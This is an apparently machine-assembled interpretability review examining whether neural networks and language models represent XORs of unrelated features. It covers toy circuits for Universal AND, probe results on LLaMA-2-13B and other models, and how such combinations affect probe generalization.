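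The trained circuit is not much better than a random layer with a trained readout. In an earlier write-up, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas froze the input weights at random values and trained only the readout, which made the loss worse by only a constant factor. The researchers who devised Universal AND had seen something similar with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, for XOR as well as AND. So gradient descent finds a circuit that shares neurons, but much of what makes the pairs readable is there before training starts.

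### Where the circuit fails

Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the neurons in each class. With the weights in the table, 1,000 neurons and three active inputs, the readout is about 1.05 for a pair that is present. When all three active inputs are outside the pair, its typical error is about 0.12. With ten active inputs, the readout for a present pair shrinks, as it does in a random layer, to about 0.44, and the typical error for an absent pair rises to about 0.22. The noise therefore grows from about a ninth of the signal to half of it.

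A network trained on ten active inputs could learn better weights than these, but Newgas's networks started to fail at about s = 10, especially when they had no more neurons than inputs. Some settled on a readout of roughly 0.4(a + b), which contains no interaction. This is the least-squares line through zero when the cases with zero, one and two active inputs count equally, since (1 × 0 + 2 × 1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.4. In others, the input weights stayed at their random starting values and training changed only the readout.

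With few active inputs, the circuit stayed dense even when the layer had 4,950 neurons, enough to compute every pair separately without error. Weight decay may explain this, because it penalizes the squares of the weights, so spreading a computation over many neurons lowers the penalty. For example, ten weights of 0.1 together incur a tenth of the penalty on a single weight of 1.

Newgas also argues that a dense circuit is more accurate than the hand-designed one because each readout averages over more neurons. By this estimate, the dense circuit is more accurate in large layers if s grows more slowly than √d/(log m)². But for 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, that expression is about 1.5, which is less than the three active inputs. The estimate therefore doesn't explain why training produced the dense circuit rather than the hand-designed one at this size.

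### XOR from the same neurons

The four classes also give XOR, through the readout

(20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C.

When only a is active, this is 20/3 × 0.15 = 1. When neither input is active, the terms cancel, and when both are active, every term is 0. Newgas trained the network only on AND, so XOR is a side effect here. The readout weights for XOR form a vector about twice as long as the one for AND, which magnifies noise from other inputs.

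This explains why XOR is readable for pairs whose AND the task requires. Marks's XOR of "true" and "banana" is harder to explain, because no task seems to require any function of that pair. Newgas suggests that sharing neurons could make such pairs readable too. Suppose a task requires ANDs within each of two separate groups of inputs but never between them. The network might still use all its neurons for both groups, because averaging over more neurons reduces the noise. Combinations of one input from each group would then also be readable. Newgas didn't train a network of this kind.

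### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

Another series of experiments used functions of single inputs rather than interactions. These experiments still test whether a network will share neurons when it has more nonlinear functions to compute than neurons.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a network 50 neurons and 100 inputs between −1 and 1, with about one input active at a time. The target for each input was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Each input had a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The stream carried xᵢ to the output, so the neurons only had to add ReLU(xᵢ).

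A simple solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. For an active input between −1 and 1, leaving out ReLU(xᵢ) produces a mean squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better and treated all the inputs about equally. It returned about 1.6 for an input of 1, where the target was 2. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

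Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to an unintended part of the target. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so the residual stream adds a little of every input to every other input's output. To match the target, the neurons must produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where Mx is a linear term that needs no nonlinear computation and the matrix M corrects for these overlaps.

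When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with M also lost its advantage immediately when they continued training it without M. Filling M with random numbers restored the advantage, which grew with the size of those numbers up to about 0.03.

When one input is active at a time and M is absent, 50 neurons can't beat the simple solution of handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the other 50. If we set each of the 100 inputs to 1 in turn and record the outputs, the correct outputs form the 100-by-100 identity matrix. A linear readout of 50 neurons can produce only a matrix of rank 50 or less, and every such matrix differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50. The simple solution reaches this minimum.

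With M added, the target is larger in some directions than in others, so the network can reduce its error by covering the 50 largest. The trained neurons' weights lay mostly in those directions. This explanation is incomplete because weights that Bhagat and colleagues built from M alone beat the simple solution by less than the trained network did. Shi and colleagues also note that the published curves come from single runs.

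### Squared error and higher powers

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so the 50 neurons only had to produce ReLU(x) for the 100 inputs. When they trained with squared error, the network computed ReLU for half the inputs and ignored the rest, as the linear algebra suggests. When they raised the error to a higher power, such as 2.5, 4 or 8, the network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across inputs divided by its mean, which measures how unevenly the error was spread, was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the higher powers, with little variation between random starts.

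Raising errors to a higher power favors many small errors over a few large ones. Twenty-five errors of 0.2 have the same total squared error as a single error of 1, but their fourth powers add up to 0.04, while the fourth power of the single error is still 1.

Under the fourth-power loss, the network gave each input a code of 5 to 7 neurons. An input has weights of about 0.34 to the neurons in its code and slightly negative weights to the others. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the readout identifies an input by its code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input to the neurons in a second input's code. For every pair of inputs with codes of equal length, the network's largest output was then the one for the second input.

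They also compared the trained network's fourth-power loss with that of three alternatives. Handling half the inputs perfectly and neglecting the rest gave 28 times the trained network's loss, or 26 times with a constant offset in the outputs for the neglected inputs. A random network gave 56 times the loss.

The choice of neurons for each code matters little, as long as the codes don't overlap much. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks using codes they chose themselves, with only three adjustable numbers: the weight inside a code, the weight outside it and the scale of the readout. The best of these networks had a loss only 12% higher than the trained network's. The codes resemble the random subsets in the hand-designed circuit for Universal AND, so training can find this kind of sharing, at least for functions of single inputs.

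*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports that the choice of loss had a similar effect in 400 small networks. After training with squared error, even the best linear readout had 19 to 32 times the minimum average interference for a code of that size. After training with the fourth power of the error, interference was almost exactly at the minimum, but random codes also come very close to it. A stricter test measured how many features can be active before some feature becomes unrecoverable. Trained codes beat untrained ones on this test by 42% in the narrowest networks and 18% in the widest. As in Newgas's experiments, training improved only modestly on random weights.

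Plain squared error also favors ignoring rare ANDs, which is why Newgas gave the rare cases more weight. The researchers who devised Universal AND also needed extra weight on the cases where the answer is 1, and they combined it with a higher power of the error. These successes are therefore weak evidence about whether a network will compute every pair when its loss doesn't emphasize the rare cases.

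### Losses closer to a language model's

Language models usually train with cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) used an equivalent loss to train a small network with one ReLU layer. Each example was a random set of tokens with random positive strengths, and the network had to give these tokens equal probability and all others almost none. The vocabulary was much larger than the number of dimensions.

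Gibson's trained network gave each token a sparse code of neurons, much as in a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores each item by switching on a few positions assigned to it. An item counts as present if all its positions are on. Stored items always count as present, but an absent item sometimes does too, because other items have switched on all its positions. The network made the same kind of mistake. When the active tokens' codes together covered an absent token's code, the absent token received about as much probability as the active ones.

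Each neuron effectively computes an OR of all the tokens whose codes include it. So cross-entropy can also lead a network to share neurons, without a higher power in the loss. But the network uses these ORs only to identify single tokens, and the target contains no ANDs or XORs. Gibson couldn't fully explain how the network makes the probabilities so equal, and stresses that there is no evidence that language models use this method.

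### Training on chosen pairs

Newgas's loss covered every pair, so the results don't show which pairs a network would compute if only some were useful. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks on tasks that required only chosen pairs. One network had 16 inputs, 16 neurons and a single output. Its task was to detect whether at least one of eight pairs was present, such as x₃ and x₁₁ or x₉ and x₁₃, with each input belonging to exactly one pair. The loss was cross-entropy, and each example had between two and six active inputs.

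The network used overlapping codes, although eight neurons could have computed the eight ANDs separately. Inputs x₃ and x₁₁ both had positive weights to the same six neurons. Inputs x₉ and x₁₃ shared four neurons, two of which were also among those six. Inputs from different pairs shared fewer neurons. For example, x₃ and x₄ shared only two, so they produced a weaker signal together than x₃ and x₁₁ did.

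Other neurons counted as evidence against the formula being true. They had weights of opposite sign for the two inputs in a pair, so they tended to respond when one input was present without the other. Adler and colleagues describe this as essentially computing an XOR. The network used these XORs even though its task was only to detect ANDs.

The network shared neurons even though it had enough to keep the pairs separate. Adler and colleagues suggest that there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones, so gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping code. If so, shared neurons alone are not evidence that a trained network was short of neurons.

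The input weights also showed which pairs the network had learned. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the weights and matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most closely with its own. This recovered almost every pair when the network had enough training data to learn its task well. Newgas's weights have no such pattern, because the loss treated all pairs alike. So training on chosen pairs does make the input weights specific to those pairs, as the scarcity view predicts. But 16 inputs form 120 pairs, and Adler and colleagues didn't report whether the ANDs or XORs of the 112 unused pairs were readable.

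They also trained networks with 32 inputs on four-way ANDs. With 16, 32 or 64 neurons, errors began once there were as many ANDs as neurons. They attribute this to the network running out of positive weights. About half the neurons provide evidence for the formula, and about half of each one's 32 input weights are positive, so n neurons have about 8n positive weights. Each AND uses four of these at every neuron in its code. With k ANDs, the average code therefore has about 2n/k neurons, and errors began when this fell to about two.

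By the same formula, 64 inputs would allow twice as many ANDs, so the limit of one AND per neuron may apply only to networks with 32 inputs. Adler and colleagues add that networks trained on pairs can handle many more ANDs because codes for pairs overlap more easily.

### Experiments still to do

The trained networks for Universal AND and for chosen pairs had one hidden layer, so errors could not build up from layer to layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ask whether deeper networks would learn anything like the correction layers that Hänni and colleagues designed. Newgas also supplied every input separately rather than in superposition, and the readout alone had 10 million weights. Only neurons were scarce, whereas in a language model dimensions and parameters are scarce too.

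Newgas also used simple data, in which the inputs were almost independent and the same number were active in every example. When Newgas varied that number, the weights no longer divided neatly into two values, but nothing else surprising happened. In real text, some features often occur together, and a few combinations matter far more than the rest.

To distinguish the three views, one could train a network on Universal AND with a loss that covers only some of the pairs, then fit probes for the omitted pairs. Newgas lists such a loss as future work. If omitted pairs are readable only as a side effect, they should be about as readable as in a random layer. If capacity is scarce, they should become less readable during training as capacity goes to the pairs in the loss. If networks learn to combine features in general, the omitted pairs should become more readable than in a random layer.

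## What probes for XOR find in language models, and whether the models use them

Ordinary language models allow a rough version of this test, because combining most pairs of features has no obvious use in predicting text. A researcher can choose two unrelated properties of a text and check whether a probe can read their XOR from a model's activations. The first sign that probes might be able to do this came from research on a different question.

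### An XOR that survives subtraction

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues tested whether CCS finds a model's knowledge or just any prominent feature. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, two copies of each movie review, one ending with the answer "positive" and the other with "negative". In a modified version, they chose "Banana" or "Shed" at random for each review and added it to the end of both copies.

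CCS trains a probe to output a number between 0 and 1 for each copy. The loss is zero if one output is 0 and the other is 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of a review can be used to construct a probe with zero loss. Let h be 1 for "Shed" and 0 for "Banana", and let t be 1 for the answer "negative" and 0 for "positive". A probe that outputs h for the positive copy and 1 − h for the negative copy has zero loss, and its output is h ⊕ t.

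The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can produce this output. It can if the activations vary along separate directions u, v and w for t, h and their XOR:

activations = t·u + h·v + (h ⊕ t)·w.

Since each word goes with half of the reviews, h and h ⊕ t both average 1/2 in each set of copies, so the two averages that CCS subtracts differ only by u. The subtraction therefore removes the answer's direction but leaves w. After the subtraction, a positive copy minus its negative partner is w for "Shed" and −w for "Banana".

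These differences form two clusters, one for each word, which requires an interaction. If the activations were the sum of one part that depends on the answer and another that depends on the rest of the prompt, the two copies would be identical after the subtraction, and there would be no clusters.

Farquhar and colleagues found the clusters. A simple method that looks for the main direction of variation in the differences identified the added word with high accuracy, but it identified the review's sentiment with only 50% accuracy, the chance level. The results of CCS varied with the probe's random starting weights, and a substantial number of its 50 runs identified the added word perfectly.

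In another experiment, the prompt described a character, Alice, whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review. The methods found Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. The XOR of her opinion and the answer has an evident use, since it shows whether the answer contradicts her, while the XOR of the answer and "Banana" has no such use.

### Marks's statements about cities

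Marks tested the idea in January 2024 with simpler texts. He took about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", some true and some false, and the negation of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

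Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023. He recorded the 5,120 activations in its residual stream at layer 14, at the period that ends each statement. He used logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, to train probes on 80% of the texts, then tested them on the rest. The probes for XORs were perfect or nearly perfect in every case he checked.

The XOR of "Alice" and "not" is the most surprising of these, because it has no natural meaning. The XOR of "not" and truth is much less surprising, because it is 1 exactly when the city is in the named country. For example, "The city of Chicago is not in the United States" contains "not" and is false, so the XOR is 1. A model has to determine whether the city is in the country before it can determine whether the statement is true. For these statements, truth is the XOR of "not" and whether the city is in the country.

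Marks also repeated the subtraction used in CCS. He subtracted the negated statements' average activations from those of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without negation, so that no linear probe could read "not". Probes could still read its XOR with "Alice" and its XOR with truth, as Shah's explanation predicts.

The XOR of "Alice" and "not" was less salient than the features it combines. Marks computed the activations' principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. "Not" lay along the first and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onward. This fits what Shah expected of most XORs.

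To see whether the XOR arises in any network with this architecture, Marks shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix. Shuffling keeps the overall statistics of the weights but destroys what the model has learned. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled network, but a probe for their XOR did no better than the 75% accuracy that an OR probe gets on the XOR task.

This control is evidence against the simplest incidental explanation, that passing features through many nonlinear layers is enough to produce the XOR. But it can't rule out that the XOR is a side effect of something the model learned, because shuffling also destroys what the model learned. The probe could also have missed a faint XOR. In a random ReLU layer, if "Alice" and "not" each supplied 1% of the input's squared length, their product would have only about 0.6% of the weight of either word in the layer's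 kernel.

### How much the scores prove

Marks trained each probe on about 2,400 texts. By Cover's formula, a linear readout in 5,120 dimensions can produce every labeling of that many points in general position, so each probe could have fit random labels perfectly. Only the scores on the 600 or so held-out texts are therefore evidence that XOR is linearly readable. Those scores are too high to be luck, since the standard error on 600 texts is only 1.8 percentage points for a probe with a true accuracy of 75%.

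The held-out texts were not independent of the training texts, however. A commenter asked why some probes on the shuffled network scored below 50%, and Marks traced this to the balance of the dataset. If "India" appears in more true than false statements in the training set, it has to appear in more false than true ones in the test set, so a probe that relies on the word does worse than chance.

This dependence affects each XOR differently. Suppose a statement is in the training set, its negation is in the test set, and a probe has only memorized which label goes with the city. Both texts have the same name, but only one contains "not", so the XOR of "Alice" and "not" differs between them and the probe gets the test example wrong. The XOR of "not" and truth is the same for both, because they name the same city and country, so the probe gets it right. The flaw could therefore have inflated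 the score for "not" and truth, but it can't explain the score for "Alice" and "not".

Marks tested the XOR of "true" and "banana" by adding the words to the end of random text generated by a model. He later extended this test to 10,000 texts, mainly to check that scores far below 50% did not recur with more data.

Other people's results were weaker. One commenter put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon reviews and probed a different model for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. The probes read the separate features with over 90% accuracy, but the XOR with at most 75%. If the name is always readable and the sentiment is readable 90% of the time, a probe that computes the OR of the two readings predicts the XOR with 70% accuracy, while one that computed their XOR would reach 90%. So this model had at most a weak interaction between the two features. The commenter called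 the results low-confidence.

Another commenter reported results for Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters. A probe for the XOR exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and only at step 16,000 of training, about a ninth of the way through the full 143,000 steps. Like the shuffled network's result, this suggests that whether a probe can find the XOR depends on what the model has learned. But the three tests used different models and different texts, so they don't show whether size, training or the choice of features caused the results to differ.

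### An XOR with an evident use

Truth and negation provide a better-documented case. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues found two directions related to truth in the activations of language models. Along one, true statements differ from false ones in the same way whether or not they are negated. Along the other, the difference reverses when the statement is negated. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations related to truth is then

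τ·g + τp·r,

where g is the general truth direction and r is the one that reverses. The product τp is the XOR of truth and negation with its sign changed according to the coding. For statements about cities, it is +1 exactly when the city is in the named country.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) followed the two directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the reversing direction was fading.

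Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers have not yet computed truth. The model seems to first work out whether the city and country match, and later combine the result with "not". The combination is useful for judging what a statement asserts, and it becomes prominent as the match result fades. One would expect this pattern if capacity is scarce and the model computes a combination for a purpose. But the measurements show only what the activations contain, not whether later layers use either direction.

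Judging truth can also require combinations of more than two features. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities, Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable much later than for statements about one or two cities. The nonlinear step itself is easy. If c is the number of cities in Germany,

ReLU(c − 1) − 2·ReLU(c − 2) + ReLU(c − 3)

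is 1 when c is 2 and 0 for every other whole number from 0 to 5. Three neurons could therefore finish the computation in one layer. The delay may come from looking up five facts and gathering them in one place, which would make layers the scarce resource rather than neurons.

More capable models seem to represent the combination of match and negation more consistently. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes for truth on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. So a model can represent the truth of affirmative statements well without representing it in a form that accounts for negation.

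### What is known about newer models

No one appears to have published a test of XORs between unrelated features in a model from 2025 or 2026. LLaMA-2-13B is far less capable than current models, and neither the argument for computing in advance nor the argument from scarcity settles whether more capable models would represent more such XORs or fewer. Newer models may have more capacity for these XORs, but they may also have learned more useful features that take up that capacity.

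The closest recent result is from *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), which studied Qwen3-32B as it worked through tasks by calling software tools. A probe predicted whether one call depended on another with an AUROC of about 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A decoder that used only the position of the calls, the tools' names and the overlap between texts reached 0.83. An agent's tasks require it to track these dependencies, so this result can't show whether the model also combines features when the combination isn't useful.

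### Readable but perhaps unused

A probe could not show that a current model uses the XOR of "Alice" and "not", even if the model did represent it. Hänni and colleagues warned of this on the basis of their random-layer theorem. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature by their strength. The weakest claim is that the activations contain the feature, and a successful probe supports little more than that. The strongest claims explain how the network computes its output, and testing them requires changing the feature and measuring how the model's behavior changes.

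A readable combination of truth and "not" in one setting also doesn't guarantee that a model handles "not" well in another. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) measured how often models change their answer when a question is negated, which usually makes the original answer wrong. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in which Poulis and colleagues could read truth regardless of negation, changed its answer only 29% of the time on average. The larger Gemma 3-27B-IT changed its answer 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna 48%. Answering a negated question is a different task from judging a statement, so Llama may have failed to compute the right combination for these questions, rather than computing it and failing to use it.

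In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) intervened on the computation behind probes for four concepts, including toxicity and truthfulness. They replaced the MLP layers of Gemma-2-2B with a transcoder, which approximates the layers' output as a sum of components, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they traced which components contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the model's preferred next token. They then removed components that appeared in only one trace or in both.

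| Components removed | Toxicity: probe score, from 103 | Toxicity: next token changed | Truthfulness: probe score, from 42 | Truthfulness: next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the trace for the probe | 41 | 0% | 30 | 25% |
| Only in the trace for the next token | 102 | 100% | 42 | 100% |
| In both traces | 37 | 38% | 3 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the components tied only to the probe cut the probe's score by more than half but did not change any next token. So a model can do a good deal of computation that makes a concept readable but does not affect its immediate output.

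This result follows partly from the method, though, because the components that appear only in the probe's trace are those the tracing already classified as unimportant for the next token. The 25% for truthfulness is therefore more surprising, because it means the tracing missed some effects on the output. Removing the shared components also changed many tokens, so the model does use some of what makes these concepts readable.

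In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the components tied only to the probe again changed no next tokens. But for truthfulness it didn't change the probe's score either, so we can't tell from that case whether the model used the readable concept. Palit and colleagues showed that a probe can read a concept the model doesn't use, but they didn't test an XOR of unrelated features, so their experiment doesn't show whether models use Marks's XORs.

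### Features that help later, or elsewhere

The preferred next token is a narrow measure of behavior, because a feature that doesn't affect it may still help the model predict a much later word. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe two ways training can produce such features. The first, which they call pre-caching, happens because attention lets later positions use what earlier positions computed, so errors at later positions can train the earlier computation. The second, circuit sharing, happens because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions also appears at others where it has no use.

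Rofin and colleagues measured both effects in a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares on the board make no difference to which moves are legal next, but the model represents them anyway. They split each training step into parts and estimated how much each part contributed to representing these squares. The 95% confidence interval for the part from predicting the next move ran from −4.7 to 2.7, so that part may have contributed nothing. The intervals for pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) were both above zero.

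The XOR of "Alice" and "not" could arise through pre-caching or circuit sharing. Pre-caching would support the utility view, since the XOR would help with some later prediction. Circuit sharing is harder to classify. A model may have a circuit that combines "not" with other features because the circuit is useful at many positions, even if the XOR it produces at the end of Marks's statements is a useless side effect.

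Rofin and colleagues also trained models with one or both routes blocked. They blocked pre-caching by preventing errors at one position from adjusting the computation at earlier positions, and they blocked circuit sharing by using separate weights for the earlier and later parts of the text. In two simple tasks, features that don't help predict the next token could be read least reliably when both routes were blocked. The same comparison for XORs would show which route produces them, but retraining a model the size of LLaMA-2-13B several times would be expensive.

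A check that takes less work is to measure whether the loss is sensitive to the XOR's direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the loss would change if the activations moved slightly in each direction. It then compares a probe's directions with random directions and with those of a control probe trained on arbitrary labels for words. In Pythia-1B, after the first 64 training steps, about 90% of measurements across 12 concepts showed more sensitivity than the control. If the loss were no more sensitive to an XOR's direction than to a random one, the model would probably not be using the XOR on the texts tested. Greater sensitivity would be harder to interpret, because in superposition the XOR's direction could overlap with that of a useful feature.

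### Finding the right direction to change

To intervene on an XOR, researchers have to choose a direction along which to change the activations, and the weights of an accurate probe may give the wrong one. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had shown that this model uses a linear representation of birth year. They then took two people born in different decades and changed the model's activation for one of them, replacing its component along the probe's direction with the other person's. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts should move toward the other person's.

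A probe trained without a penalty on large weights read birth years most accurately, but swapping along its direction left the mean squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe trained with a suitable penalty read birth years less accurately, but swapping along its direction reduced the error to 7.1. Swapping along a direction trained for this purpose reduced it to 6.4.

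The reason is that an unpenalized probe favors directions along which the activations hardly vary. Along each principal component, the probe's weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. In a finite sample, a component that has nothing to do with the target still has a small covariance with it by chance. This covariance is proportional to the component's standard deviation. When λ is zero, dividing by the variance gives a component with a hundredth of the standard deviation a typical weight a hundred times as large. The penalty keeps the denominator from getting so small.

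This matters for Marks's XORs because they appeared only in minor principal components and he had fewer examples than dimensions. If changing the activations along one of his probes' directions had no effect, the model might still use the XOR along a different direction. A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether its direction is the right one. In medical tasks, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two ways of finding directions for three kinds of failure. The two sets of directions had quite different geometry but classified the failures almost equally accurately (51.2% and 51.5%).

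The XOR's direction can also be estimated without a probe. Let μ(a,b) be the average activations for each of the four cases. Then

w = [μ(1,0) + μ(0,1) − μ(0,0) − μ(1,1)] / 2

is zero if the effects of a and b simply add. If the activations also vary along a separate direction for a ⊕ b, w is that direction. Adding w to the activations for a text whose XOR is 0, or subtracting it from those for a text whose XOR is 1, flips the XOR while leaving the contributions of a and b unchanged. Since this estimate uses averages, it doesn't magnify minor components as a probe can.

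### An experiment that could separate the views

Flipping the XOR is most informative when the task depends on it. For example, a prompt could give several statements labeled with the XOR of "Alice" and "not", then ask the model to label a new statement. The experimenter would flip the XOR at layer 14 while the model processes the new statement, and separately flip "Alice" or "not".

If later layers select from combinations that earlier layers computed in advance, as Branwen suggested, flipping the XOR should change the label. If the XOR is an unused side effect, the model should compute the label in later layers from the separate features, so flipping "Alice" or "not" would change the label but flipping the XOR would not. The test is uninformative if the model can't learn the task from the examples.

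A flip creates activations that never occur naturally. With separate directions for a, b and a ⊕ b, there are eight combinations of values, but real texts produce only the four in which the third value is the XOR of the first two. A change in the output might therefore just be a reaction to unfamiliar activations. To test for this, the experimenter should compare the flip with changes of the same size in random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the XOR direction. The experimenter should also check that the flip moves the output toward the label that the new XOR implies, since a general disturbance would be unlikely to do that consistently.

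Later layers might also recompute the XOR from "Alice" and "not", undoing the flip. Reading the XOR again a few layers later would reveal this. If the XOR had returned to its original value, an unchanged label would not show that the model ignores the XOR at layer 14.

A changed label would show that the model can use the XOR, but not why it has one. A side effect could become useful when a prompt calls for it, even if it had never improved predictions in training. To test whether training maintains the XOR because it is useful, one could remove its variation across a large and varied sample of ordinary text and measure the loss at all later positions. If the XOR is maintained for its usefulness, the loss should increase more than it does when equally salient random directions are removed, though the increase may be concentrated in a few unusual texts. If the XOR is incidental, there should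 be no extra increase, even when a probe reads it perfectly.

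## How readable combinations affect generalization

Even if a model never uses an XOR that its activations contain, the XOR can mislead a probe, or a later layer in training, because the readout can use it as a second way to fit the data. Marks argued that if language models represent XORs of arbitrary features, probes should fail whenever the test data differ systematically from the training data. His probes found such XORs in every case he checked, yet contrary to this prediction, probes often work on new kinds of data.

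### A probe trained while another feature stays constant

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for positive sentiment, a, on movie reviews and tests it on product reviews. Let b be "is a product review", so b is 0 throughout training and 1 throughout testing. In training, a ⊕ b always equals a, so the data can't show which of the two the probe should read. In testing, a ⊕ b is always the opposite of a, so a probe that reads a ⊕ b instead of a is wrong every time.

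An actual probe mixes the two. Let the activations move by +α or −α along one direction depending on a, and by +β or −β along a perpendicular direction depending on a ⊕ b. If noise is equal in all directions, the probe weights the two directions in the ratio α to β. Multiplying weights by activations and adding up gives scores of

±(α² + β²) in training and ±(α² − β²) in testing.

The margin, which is the distance from a score to the threshold, therefore shrinks by the factor

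(α² − β²) / (α² + β²).

In Marks's version, a and the XOR are equally salient, so β = α and the margin is zero. Every test case lands on the threshold, and accuracy falls to 50%.

Shah replied that the probe might rely almost entirely on a if a is more salient than the XOR, but doubted that this was the explanation. With equal noise, the probe doesn't do this, since an XOR half as strong as a still gets half as much weight. Shah also replied that the larger activations for a could outweigh the reversed XOR, which the formula confirms. At β = α/2 the factor is 0.6, so without noise the probe still classifies every test case correctly.

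The smaller margin matters when there is noise. The table shows how changing b affects two probes, one 99% accurate and the other 90% accurate on texts like their training texts.

| Strength of the XOR, β/α | Margin factor | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy of the 99% probe | Accuracy of the 90% probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 100% | 92% | 78% |
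| 0.75 | 0.28 | 100% | 74% | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | −0.60 | 0% | 8% | 22% |

A weak XOR can reduce a probe's accuracy far more when b changes if there is little noise along the XOR's direction. The most accurate probe on the training distribution weights each direction by its signal divided by the variance of its noise. Suppose a has a strength of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the XOR has a strength of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. The weights are then 4 for a and 62.5 for the XOR. This probe is right on 99.9% of texts like those in training, but on only 24% once b changes. A probe that uses the difference between the two classes' averages as its direction is about 98% accurate in both cases.

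Penalizing large weights moves a probe toward the second solution, as it did for the birth-year probes of Emneby and colleagues. In circuits like Newgas's, the weights for reading an XOR are about 2.4 times as large as those for a single feature. The margin factor in such circuits would be about 0.7 if the two directions were perpendicular.

### When many features change at once

Real datasets hold many features constant. If k of them change between training and testing, and the XOR of each with feature a has strength β, the factor becomes (α² − kβ²)/(α² + kβ²). When β = α/2, four such features reduce the margin to zero.

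In a random layer, each pair is much weaker than a single feature, but there are also many more pairs. Take a very wide random ReLU layer without a bias, many equally strong features coded as ±1, and training data in which only a varies. If a fraction q of the other features then change, the layer's kernel gives the combined effect of every readable combination that includes a. The margin shrinks by the factor

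1 − arccos(1 − 2q)/π.

This is 0.94 when 1% of the other features change, 0.80 when 10% do and 0.5 when half do. It reaches zero only when all of them change. Probes on a layer full of readable combinations can therefore get worse gradually, rather than abruptly, as the test data move away from the training data. Marks described this as how probes usually behave.

Shah saw nothing new in this kind of failure, because a and a ⊕ b are spuriously correlated in the training data. He compared it to an agent that learned to play a game in which monsters were almost always present, and then kept collecting shields when there were no monsters. Marks answered that the agent had learned from an ordinary correlation between collecting shields and scoring well, whereas XORs cause trouble even when none of the basic features are correlated.

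A researcher who knows about b can add training texts in which b is present. Without noise, one such text for each value of a is enough for the widest-margin probe to stop using the XOR completely, since the XOR no longer helps. Marks doubted that anyone could do this for every feature a model represents, let alone for arbitrary functions of those features. Sampling diverse text at random varies many features at once, but not those that stay constant throughout the dataset, such as its language.

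### Which XORs mislead probes in language models

Marks also tested how well truth probes transfer between kinds of statements about cities. A probe trained only on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", although the XOR of "Alice" and truth was readable. A probe trained on statements without "not" transferred much less well to negated ones.

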